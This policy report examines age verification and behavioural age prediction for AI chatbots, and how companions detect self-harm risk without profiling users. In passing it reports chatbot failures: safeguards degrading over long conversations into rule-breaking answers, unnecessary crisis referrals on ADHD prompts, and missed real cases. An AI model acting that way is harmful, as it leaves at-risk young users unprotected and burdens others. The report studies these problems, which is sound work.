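Neither technique can hide what the user reveals in other ways. A companion's provider may have the cousin's email address, payment card and internet address, and she may tell the chatbot her name and where she works. The credential only ensures that the age check doesn't add to what the provider already knows.

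### The EU's age verification app

The European Commission published a blueprint for an anonymous age verification app in July 2025. The Commission says two contractors, Scytáles and T-Systems, supported its design and development. The user uploads a passport or national identity card, and the service receives only a yes or no on whether the user is old enough, according to Mobile ID World's *EU Clears Anonymous Age Verification App for Deployment*. The Commission declared the app technically ready in April 2026, and it then entered a pilot phase, according to The Next Web's *The EU says its age verification app is ready* (2026).

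France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the system in their national digital wallets during 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. The Commission has recommended that all member states make age verification available by the end of the year. Even if they do, PPC Land pointed out, the app will reach only people who install it, set it up and use it when asked. Demand may grow if the proposed EU KIDS Act passes, because it would extend age checks to AI services (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*).

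The system's privacy protections are now stronger in the specification. In July 2026 the software developer Arne Babenhauserheide objected that the specification recommended zero-knowledge proofs but didn't require them (Babenhauserheide, 2026, *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea*). The Commission made them mandatory in an August revision, but kept a plain presentation of the signed credential as a fallback. That fallback brings back the signature that an issuer could match, so privacy in practice will depend on how often phones and websites use it.

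Babenhauserheide's other objections still apply. Users have to renew their credentials every three months, which gives the issuer regular contact with their phones. They also have to identify themselves to enrol, so an approved issuer could accumulate identity data that criminals would want to steal. An issuer that deletes the data after signing has much less data for criminals to steal, but users can't check whether it has deleted it.

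Security researchers have also found possible weaknesses. *Επαλήθευση ηλικίας στην ΕΕ*, a Greek technology report from August, describes one researcher who says he has bypassed the app twice (Amprazis, 2026). If minors could use such a bypass, they could pass as adults. The zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this, because it protects only against leaks of adults' identities. The Commission has since published an analysis of the threats to the system, and in April it had already recommended independent security reviews of the national versions (European Commission, 2026).

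To stop people copying a credential to someone else's phone, the system ties it to secure hardware in the original device, but this excludes some honest users. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) reports that the requirement worries people who use Linux or modified versions of Android. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a public discussion of the specification, a critic urged the project to drop a plan to rely on Google's and Apple's device checks, which could let two American companies influence which phones Europeans can use to prove their age. Hardware checks also can't stop an adult from passing the age check and then handing the phone to a child.

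### Should every adult have to prove their age?

The broadest objection to age checks is that they burden everyone in order to find a minority, because a provider can't ask only minors for proof before it knows who they are. Adults who talk to a companion about an illness, their sexuality or an abusive partner have good reason not to want their identity checked first, and some will stay away if they don't trust the check. Babenhauserheide calls the EU's system "forced identification". Adults without a passport or a recent phone lose access unless the provider offers another method.

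Supporters of age checks can reply that shops have long asked young-looking customers for proof of age, and that a zero-knowledge credential reveals less than an ID card shown at a till. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites and treated the burden on adults as incidental. But that case concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, so it doesn't settle whether a state may require an age check before an adult talks to a chatbot about a bereavement.

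European data protection regulators accept age checks on conditions, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set out ten principles for them in a February 2025 statement. A service should first assess whether the risk to children justifies a check, and then use the least intrusive method that works. It should collect only the data it needs and use them only for the check. The check shouldn't give the service a new way to identify, locate, profile or track people. Other principles cover security, transparency and automated decisions, so users should be able to challenge a wrong result. By these standards, storing passport scans to keep children from using a companion for homework help would be hard to defend, much harder than using a zero-knowledge check to keep them from sexual role-play.

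The burden on adults also depends on which features require proof of age. A provider could make the basic chatbot safe enough for a 13-year-old and ask for proof of age only when someone wants romantic conversation or another adult feature. Most adults who use it for recipes or job applications would then never have to prove their age. New York's law on twelve restricted features already allows roughly this.

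## Can a chatbot infer a false age from behaviour, and may it?

A provider can guess users' ages from how they use its chatbot instead of asking every user for a passport. OpenAI has done this in ChatGPT since January 2026. Age prediction can find children who typed a false birth date, but it misses some of them and wrongly restricts some adults, and the provider has to analyse nearly everyone's behaviour. Regulators in Britain and Australia accept the method on conditions, but it may well be unlawful in the EU.

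### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI's model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it combines the user's stated age with the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and switches it on automatically* (2026) reports that the model uses more than 2,000 signals in total and that OpenAI calls the method minimally invasive of privacy.

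Login times reveal fairly little about a person. Conversation topics reveal much more, and a company can't identify them without analysing what the user wrote.

The prediction can override a stated age. If Leila had signed up as a 19-year-old, her evening chats about chemistry tests might still lead OpenAI to treat her as a minor. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the company has moved such accounts into a restricted version of the chatbot, along with the accounts of users who say they are 13 to 17. This version limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It also avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI shows no advertisements in these accounts. When it launched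 age prediction, it said it would apply the safer settings whenever it wasn't confident about someone's age.

If the system moves an adult into the teen version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never sees the images. After verification, it stops running age prediction on the account.

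The surest way to stop the behavioural analysis is to show a face or a document to a third party, a step that age prediction was supposed to spare most people. OpenAI hides this verification option from accounts it has already identified as belonging to adults, so a correctly classified adult who dislikes the analysis may only be able to object by email. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many of the adults who complained about being misclassified minded the extra step less than having to hand over more personal details because of the chatbot's mistake.

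### Character.AI, Meta and Google

Character.AI introduced its own system in late 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Its model inferred age from the types of characters a user chose, combined with other data from the site and from third parties, according to a summary of The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. The company said most users wouldn't have to provide additional personal data (PiunikaWeb, 2025), but data from third parties are additional too, even if the user doesn't provide them. Adults could appeal through Persona, which kept identity documents for a week.

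Adults wrongly classified as minors lost more on Character.AI than they do on ChatGPT. They lost the main thing Character.AI offered, whereas they can still use ChatGPT with some topics removed.

Meta and Google have used similar methods for longer. *Behavioural profiling for age assurance* (Shaffique and van der Hof, 2025), by two legal scholars at Leiden University, compiles what the companies had disclosed by 2024. Meta trained what it calls an adult classifier on profile information and on how users interact with other people and with content. The classifier uses, for example, the age mentioned in birthday greetings and whether someone has given different ages on Facebook and Instagram. Google analyses activity in its services, whether or not the user has signed in, to judge if a person is probably over 18. These descriptions cover social networks and Google accounts, so they don't show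 how either company estimates ages in its chatbots.

None of these disclosures includes an error rate. Shaffique and van der Hof found no public figures on how many people Meta had profiled in this way or how accurate the results were. In the Irish data protection regulator's published decision about TikTok, the passages on the company's age verification technology are blacked out. OpenAI's launch announcement and help page give no error rates either. The best available figure for ChatGPT is from a Wall Street Journal story, summarised by The Decoder, which reported that the system misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would mean some 12 million undetected minors. Outsiders can't check whether the system has improved since.

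OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content, but has postponed it indefinitely. The plan illustrates why the acceptable error rate depends on what the adult version allows. Misclassifying 12% of minors as adults matters much less if the adult version differs only slightly from the teen version than if it includes erotic content.

### How well can a model tell age from text?

In the most relevant experiment, *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 8,328 synthetic Chinese dialogues, some based on anonymised requests for emotional support and others on school and adult courses. They tested their systems on 1,665 of these, split evenly between minors and adults. No speaker in the test dialogues stated an age or school stage, so the systems had to rely on hints such as exams, parental rules, rent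 or shift work. The adults were deliberately hard to classify, and included university students and people studying for professional exams.

With a simple prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite identified 88% of the minors, and 83% of the speakers it labelled as minors were minors. The researchers then made the model quote evidence from the dialogue for each judgement and check that the evidence concerned the speaker, so that a mother who mentioned her son's homework wouldn't be labelled a minor. The improved system identified 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it labelled as minors were minors. These results imply that the improved system wrongly labelled about 6% of adults as minors, compared with 18% for the simple prompt.

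People don't find the task easy either. Fifty adult volunteers judged 40 dialogues, chosen to include many difficult ones, and were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy on the borderline cases was 55%, barely better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using such a prediction alone to trigger automated actions with serious consequences. They recommend human review of uncertain cases and a way to appeal. Their results may overstate how well the method works, because real teenagers write less tidily than synthetic ones and some pretend to be older.

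*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results with shorter texts from younger children. The researchers gave language models recordings of 250 American children aged about 8 to 11 talking about science, and separately gave them transcripts of the same speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash and an audio version of GPT-4o each judged more than half of the children to be over 13 from transcripts of clips lasting about 30 seconds. When given the recordings, Gemini judged 11.6% to be over 13 and GPT-4o judged 2.5%. When the researchers cut the transcripts to about six seconds of speech, Gemini's average estimate rose from 11.3 years to 16.2.

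Newer models than these now exist, but a few sentences about a science lesson contain few clues to age, which limits how accurately any model can predict it. A provider can improve its predictions by analysing more text or more weeks of activity, so greater accuracy tends to require more monitoring.

The same study found problems that a provider could easily miss:

- A third model, Nemotron, put the average age of the children at 22.4 from the six-second transcripts, yet when asked directly whether the speaker was over 13, it said yes for only 1.2% of them.
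- When GPT-4o refused to answer, the error rate depended on what the product did next. On the six-second recordings, it wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 42.5% of its valid answers. Treating every refusal as "child" would have cut the overall rate to 14.7%, and treating every refusal as "adult" would have raised it to 80.1%.
- OpenAI replaced one of the models during the study, and the new one never gave an age at all.

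A published error rate is hard to interpret unless the company also explains how it treats missing answers and which version of the model it tested. Stewart and colleagues found that none of the child safety regulations they reviewed specified an acceptable error rate.

### What the errors mean for a million accounts

Suppose that a provider has a million accounts, that minors hold 10% of them, and that its system has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 94%. The sensitivity matches the press figure for ChatGPT and the specificity is close to the best result on the Chinese dialogues, but no known system has been shown to achieve both on real users.

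The system would catch 88,000 of the 100,000 minors and miss 12,000. It would also restrict 54,000 of the 900,000 adults. The positive predictive value would be 88,000 / (88,000 + 54,000), or about 62%, so more than a third of the accounts in the teen version would belong to adults. The Chinese system's labels were correct 94% of the time largely because half of its test speakers were minors.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

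| Assumed share of minors | Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Restricted accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 94% | 12,000 | 54,000 | 62% |
| 10% | 95% | 85% | 5,000 | 135,000 | 41% |
| 10% | 70% | 99% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 89% |
| 3% | 88% | 94% | 3,600 | 58,200 | 31% |

Choosing the safer settings in doubtful cases moves a provider from the first row towards the second. In this example, that protects 7,000 more minors and restricts 81,000 more adults, or about 12 adults for each additional minor. That may be fair if an adult loses only violent role play and can get it back with a selfie. It's harder to defend if the adult loses a companion they talk to every day, or has no document and lives in a country where Persona asks for one.

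Providers like prediction because fewer adults have to prove their age. In this example, if the service checked everyone's documents, all 900,000 adults would have to do so to use the adult version. With prediction, only 54,000 would. The other 846,000 would notice nothing, although the company would have analysed their behaviour too.

Some of those adults are probably misjudged more often than others. Someone who goes back to school at 30 may write like a pupil. Shaffique and van der Hof warn that predictions based on typical behaviour can misjudge people with disabilities, neurodivergent people and people from cultures that the system wasn't trained on. Shared accounts also cause errors.

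### When a user says "I'm 13"

A provider doesn't need to predict a user's age when the user reveals it. For example, someone whose account has an adult birth date might write, "I'm 13 and my mum took my phone." A message check can pick out the age, and the provider then needs to store only "under 18", not the message or a history of the user's habits.

An inference that a user is a child could still be wrong, because the user might be writing a story, quoting a friend or remembering their own childhood. The chatbot can ask. If the user confirms being a child, that answer deserves some trust, because users who admit to being children usually lose features, whereas those who claim to be adults gain them. On the same logic, New York's new law lets operators accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be under 18.

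What the provider then has to do depends on the law:

- Under COPPA, nothing changes for a 13-year-old. If the user had written "I'm 12", a provider that knew this would need a parent's consent to go on collecting the child's data.
- In California, the operator takes on SB 243's duties towards known minors. Adam's Law will replace those duties in 2027 with rules that depend less on what the operator happens to learn.
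- Colorado's privacy law imposes extra duties on companies that know a user is under 18 or "willfully disregard" it. Georgetown Law (2025) studied how this standard might apply to Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI, and whether their existing practices already meet it.
- In the EU, the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so a provider shouldn't keep relying on a birth date that the user has contradicted. If it relies on consent, it may also need a parent's.
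- In India, judging by the wording of the law, the duty to get a parent's consent won't depend on whether the provider knew the user was a child.

Courts haven't settled whether a company legally knows something that only its chatbot software has processed. A provider could argue that no employee saw the message giving the child's age. That argument becomes weak if the chatbot replies with advice for 13-year-olds, or if its memory feature stores the age, as ChatGPT's allegedly did with Adam Raine's. Colorado's standard would weaken it further, because a company that records a child's age and leaves the adult settings on looks very much as if it is disregarding that information.

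A prediction is less clearly knowledge. In the first row of the table, a restricted account has only a 62% chance of belonging to a minor. Where duties begin only when a company knows a user is a minor, a company can avoid creating evidence against itself by never predicting ages, and one that does predict them may take on duties its competitors escape. A "willful disregard" standard reduces the advantage of not predicting ages but doesn't require a company to look for minors.

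### Why prediction may be disproportionate in the EU

Shaffique and van der Hof argue that behavioural profiling is unlikely to be a lawful way to establish age under the GDPR. The regulation's broad definition of profiling covers predicting a person's age, so a company needs a legal ground to do it. Two of the obvious grounds are the child's consent and a contract with the user. The company can't use either to justify the profiling, because it would first have to know whether the user is old enough to consent or to make a contract.

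That leaves a legal obligation to check ages or the company's legitimate interest in doing so. Both require the processing to be necessary. The EU's Court of Justice has held that processing isn't necessary if the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less. Shaffique and van der Hof think privacy-friendly age verification is such a means, and point to the zero-knowledge proofs that European regulators recommend. Prediction uses more data and is less certain. Even if prediction were necessary, a company relying on legitimate interest would still have to weigh that interest against its users' rights, especially those of children.

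They also doubt that it complies with Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects, and they knew of no EU or national law authorising this use. Their main example is Google, which can restrict the account of someone it believes is too young. ChatGPT's teen version is milder because the account stays open, so OpenAI could argue that the effect isn't significant enough. Character.AI would have had more trouble making that argument.

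Their case depends on whether age credentials work as well as prediction. A credential can prove that someone was over 18 when they presented it, but it can't reveal that a 12-year-old has since borrowed the account. Prediction might, which Shaffique and van der Hof count among its advantages. The EU's age verification app was still in a pilot phase in 2026, so a provider could say that most of its users had no credential to show. This defence will weaken as more countries offer the app. It already looks weak for a provider that could reserve its riskiest features for people who choose to prove their age and give everyone else a safer chatbot.

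The two scholars worry most about the data being used for other purposes. A company that profiles users for advertising can get an age estimate as a by-product, and calling the profiling a child safety measure makes it look more legitimate. The EU bans video-sharing platforms from using minors' age-check data commercially, but the ban doesn't cover adults' data, which make up most of what an age prediction system collects.

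### What British, Australian and Indian rules allow

According to Shaffique and van der Hof, Britain's Information Commissioner accepts behavioural profiling for age checks if the company uses it proportionately, is confident enough that it is accurate and fair, and does not use the data for anything else. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has suggested profiling as a second check on some platforms, to support self-declaration or find children who got past the first check. The company should be open about the profiling and limit how it uses the data.

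Regulators don't all agree about using profiling to check age. Spain's data protection authority has said it isn't necessary, and Britain's Ofcom has taken no position on how effective it is.

The British and Australian conditions are sensible, but the public can't tell whether companies meet them. A company might show its error rates to a regulator privately, but if it doesn't publish them, users have to take the company's word that the system is fair to people like them. Requiring companies to publish sensitivity and specificity by age group and language would reveal little about any individual.

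India's exemption for confirming that a user is not a child clearly suits a document check. A provider could argue that it also covers a prediction from behaviour, since the wording doesn't limit the method. But India's monitoring ban applies only to children, so the exemption matters only for users who turn out to be children. Once the system has concluded that Leila is probably a minor, the provider can no longer claim to be confirming that she isn't one. The exemption is therefore a reasonable basis for a short check that ends with an answer, but a poor one for a system that continually reassesses every account. No Indian authority has ruled on this yet.

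### Who has to be profiled to find the children?

Data protection law gives children extra protection against profiling, but a provider that relies on age prediction has to profile its users to find out which of them are children. Adults can avoid ChatGPT's age prediction by verifying their age, though not all of them have that option. A 15-year-old who has truthfully given her age has little to gain from the analysis, because she already has the teen protections. But the only exemption OpenAI lists is for people who have verified their age.

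A provider could exempt her at once. It could also estimate age only when a user asks for something that minors shouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues built a separate step that decides whether to estimate age, because they thought a mention of school didn't justify an estimate every time. This step still has to read each request, and it missed about 14% of the test cases in which an estimate was warranted. But a system built this way wouldn't need a running record of when people log in or what they talk about.

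## How can a companion recognise self-harm risk without building a profile?

A companion can detect most explicit statements about suicide without storing anything about the child. Indirect signs are harder to detect because they often make sense only alongside other messages. How much the provider stores also depends on how it responds to a sign of risk. The companion can reply more carefully without keeping a record, but telling a parent requires someone to know who the child is and why she may be in danger.

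### From a message to a response

When Leila sends a message, the chatbot may recognise that she is in distress, and a separate classifier may assess the text at the same time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes both methods. The company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, reply supportively and suggest a crisis line. Its classifiers then block replies that break its rules, with stronger protections for minors. A provider can discard the results of these checks as soon as the reply appears.

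Crisis help can also appear outside the reply. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai, a service for adults, and triggers a banner listing helplines. Under Anthropic's published protocol for these cases, the banner also appears for fiction centred on suicide and for users who want to help someone else. Such a loose trigger is acceptable because showing the banner doesn't disclose anything about the user to others. The site uses the user's location to choose the helplines, and she decides whether to call one.

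Human review is the first step that almost unavoidably creates a record. A reviewer needs to read the conversation, identify the account and record the decision. If the reviewer then contacts a parent, a friend or an ambulance service, the company has shared information about the child's mental health that it cannot take back.

### What longer context adds

Chatbots handle explicit messages well. When Anthropic tested single messages that showed clear risk, its three newest models in late 2025 responded appropriately 98.6% to 99.3% of the time. They refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research.

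Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did worse in longer conversations, responding appropriately in 86% and 78% of scenarios respectively. Part of the drop may be due to stricter marking, since the longer test also assessed whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing.

A cleaner way to measure the value of context is to have a model judge the same message with and without the surrounding conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) did this with more than 40 language models, using chats from public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide, and found that context was important for reliable assessment. People in those groups write about suicide far more often than a companion's users do, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary chat.

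OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% after the company trained ChatGPT to connect earlier warning signs with later requests. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

Long conversations can also weaken the chatbot's own safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. But in November, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), an assessment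 of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI carried out with Stanford psychiatrists, found that performance still "degraded dramatically" in longer chats.

The two findings are compatible because a chatbot could refuse dangerous requests throughout a long conversation and still not recognise that the user was getting worse. The long-conversation results that OpenAI charted concerned users who asked for self-harm instructions, whereas the psychiatrists' scenarios covered 13 mental health conditions whose symptoms emerged gradually.

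A separate classifier may help because it can assess the latest part of the conversation afresh, without having to stay in character as a friend. Newer chatbots are also better at changing their approach partway through a conversation. Anthropic had its models continue real conversations in which users had described mental health struggles to older models. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

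There is less evidence about history checks. OpenAI reports a 39% improvement on suicide and self-harm cases that span several conversations. Its tests covered cases in which an earlier chat changed the meaning of a later request. They don't show whether a system would notice a slow decline, such as Leila no longer mentioning her friends, which only a history check could catch.

Relying on history can also delay a response. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in 2026, the chatbot's alerts to parents seemed to depend more on weeks of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one message. A system designed that way could miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after a year of using the chatbot for homework.

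### How well do chatbots respond to suicidal users?

Companies mostly publish scores for their chatbots' replies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that, on another difficult set, the score for conversations involving self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933. OpenAI chose hard cases for both tests, so the error rates should be higher than in ordinary use.

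Later results are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports no statistically significant difference on self-harm between GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT's previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than Sol on self-harm tests for users under 18 and also improved on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger. Comparable figures for Google's Gemini and Character.AI are hard to find.

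None of these scores measures the sensitivity or specificity of an alarm. A chatbot can fail to recognise that a child is suicidal and still reply acceptably, for instance if it would refuse the same request from anyone. Experts also disagree about what counts as a good reply. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge responses on mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

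Independent testers have found larger gaps. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same 390 mental health prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted crisis help. ChatGPT suggested a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% after it. It encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult in 87% of cases before the launch and 94% after it.

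It did better on the suicide and self-harm prompts, offering some resource in 88% of cases both before and after the launch. But the share of cases in which it named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. On depression prompts that warranted help, that share fell from 63% to 3%. The underlying model may have changed between the two periods, so the new teen settings aren't necessarily the cause.

ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists thought none of those prompts called for them. It was missing real cases while raising false alarms on a common and much less dangerous subject. The institute warns that teenagers who see too many unnecessary referrals may have stopped reading them by the time they need one.

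The teen protections also don't help a child whom the provider treats as an adult. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They discussed puberty and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that age, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The simulated users had one of four levels of suicide risk and varied in how openly they disclosed it, so the test can distinguish failures with guarded users from failures with frank ones. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. But the simulated users weren't specifically teenagers, and the conversations stopped after 20 turns, too soon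 to show how a chatbot behaves after several hours.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used a model to score each reply separately. The model received a description of the user's situation but not the earlier conversation, so that previous replies wouldn't influence the score. This is a fair way to compare replies, but a live message check has no such description and must infer the child's situation from what she writes.

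### Why most alarms could be false

As a rough base rate, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's data that more than a million users discuss suicide and self-harm each week. These figures cover all ages, and the rate could be much higher on a companion that attracts lonely teenagers.

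Suppose a provider checks a million users each week with a classifier whose sensitivity is 90% and whose specificity is 99%. At OpenAI's rate, 1,500 of them show explicit signs. The classifier catches 1,350 and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people.

PPV = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

Nearly nine out of ten flagged users would have shown no such signs. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and changes the other two assumptions. The 1% rate is an invented figure for a companion with many distressed users.

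| Base rate | PPV at 99% specificity | PPV at 99.9% | PPV at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (messages on ChatGPT) | 4% | 31% | 82% |
| 0.15% (weekly users of ChatGPT) | 12% | 57% | 93% |
| 1% (hypothetical companion) | 48% | 90% | 99% |

False alarms also accumulate. With a specificity of 99.9% and independent errors, a teenager who is never suicidal has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of weekly checks. At 99% specificity, the chance is about 41%. A correct alarm on these definitions means only that someone has expressed suicidal thoughts or plans, and not everyone who does so is in immediate danger.

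Whether a PPV of 12% is good enough depends on what the provider does with the alarm. Let *B* be the good that a correct alarm does and *H* the harm that a false one does. Acting on alarms does more good than harm if

PPV × *B* > (1 − PPV) × *H*, or equivalently PPV > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the companion responds with a kind reply and a crisis number, a false alarm may do a hundredth as much harm as a correct one does good. The response is then justified if the PPV exceeds about 1%, and this classifier's PPV is 12%. If the provider instead calls a parent or the police, a false alarm could expose what a child said in confidence, lead to punishment or bring officers to the home at night. If that does a quarter as much harm as a correct alarm does good, the PPV has to exceed 20%, so a provider shouldn't make such calls based on this classifier alone.

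These ratios are guesses, and the right ones differ between families. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's test characters was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father and feared he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. For a real child in her position, an alert to the father could be dangerous even if the classifier was right.

### When a person reads the conversation

Human review can remove many false alarms before anyone outside the company hears of them. OpenAI uses it for Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets a user name an adult to contact in a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, an automated system first flags a possible serious risk, and ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they agree that it may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short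 notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way. The notice does not include any part of the conversation.

Warning the user first gives them a chance to contact the person themselves, but it could also lead some users to stop writing or delete the chat. A feature that users have to set up in advance helps only those who did so, and NPR points out that someone in crisis may find the setup difficult.

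If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the notice goes to the parent. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) promises that the company will share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the child. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but might refer people who threatened others.

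Human review also intrudes on privacy. In the example above, reviewers would read the conversations of 11,335 people a week to find 1,350 who had shown explicit signs. Review is also hard to do at scale. OpenAI claims over a billion weekly users, and at the same rates its system would flag more than 11 million of them every week. If each case took five minutes, the company would need about 24,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that "cannot keep up". A company with too few reviewers will probably send them only the most alarming cases and miss more of the subtle ones.

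A companion can give a crisis number without building a profile, but that may not be enough. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, a young woman who died by suicide. It is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, says that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

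Specialised services can do more than general chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps. It rated one of the most popular an "unacceptable" risk but identified a safer approach. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that explicit disclosures to mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A small service whose users have signed up for mental health support can staff such a system more easily than the provider of a general chatbot can, and a smaller share of its alarms will be false because a larger share of its users are at risk.

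A provider could offer to connect the child directly to a counsellor, as a middle option between displaying a helpline number and phoning a parent. The child would choose whether to accept and what to tell the counsellor, and the provider wouldn't need to share the conversation. This wouldn't reach a child who refuses, so it can't replace emergency referral when a child has said she is about to harm herself.

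### What a provider can avoid storing

In the most private design, the provider checks each message together with the rest of the conversation, adjusts the reply and keeps no record of the judgement. It can still count crisis referrals for California's annual report. But no warning carries over to the next conversation, so if Leila says tonight that she wants to die and asks an ambiguous question in a new chat tomorrow, the chatbot will interpret the question without that context. The provider also cannot detect that it has given the same child the same hotline number 20 times, a problem that the Raine case illustrates.

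A temporary risk state covers more of the evening. Once Leila says something alarming, the system sets a marker such as "raised" or "urgent", which makes the chatbot more cautious about everything that follows. The marker remains even if the conversation grows too long for the chatbot to process its beginning. The system deletes the marker when the session ends.

Deciding when a session ends is difficult. Many companions keep one thread open for months, so a marker tied to the thread would become a permanent label. If opening a new chat cleared the marker, a teenager could remove the added caution with one tap. A marker that expires after a set time, for example twelve hours after the last worrying message, would work better. It would also fit New York's restriction on using personal matters that a minor disclosed earlier.

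A temporary marker also helps when a child takes back what she said. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but still recommended talking to an adult. Deleting the disclosures respects the user's wishes, but teenagers also say they were joking when they are frightened. With a temporary marker, the system could delete the details at once and stay cautious until the marker expired.

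OpenAI keeps information for longer. Its safety summaries are short factual notes about earlier conversations, which a specially trained model writes only in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, doesn't use them for general personalisation and consults them only for a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The announcement doesn't give the retention period, which matters a great deal because it could be two days or a year.

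Such summaries could connect Leila's headphones with what she said three weeks ago about hurting herself, if the earlier note still existed. They would miss a gradual decline in which no single change was serious enough for a note. They are also still profiles, so the GDPR's conditions on health data would apply, and probably India's monitoring ban too. A provider could reduce the intrusion by storing only the date of the last crisis referral, but even that would show that the child once seemed at risk.

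Asking the child is the simplest way to learn more about the risk without storing more data. When Leila writes that she won't need her headphones, the chatbot can ask whether she is thinking about killing herself, and her answer may make weeks of records unnecessary. ChatGPT for Teens seems to have moved away from such questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that before the launch, virtually all of ChatGPT's replies to prompts that warranted crisis help included a question, often to check on the user's safety, compared with 13% afterwards.

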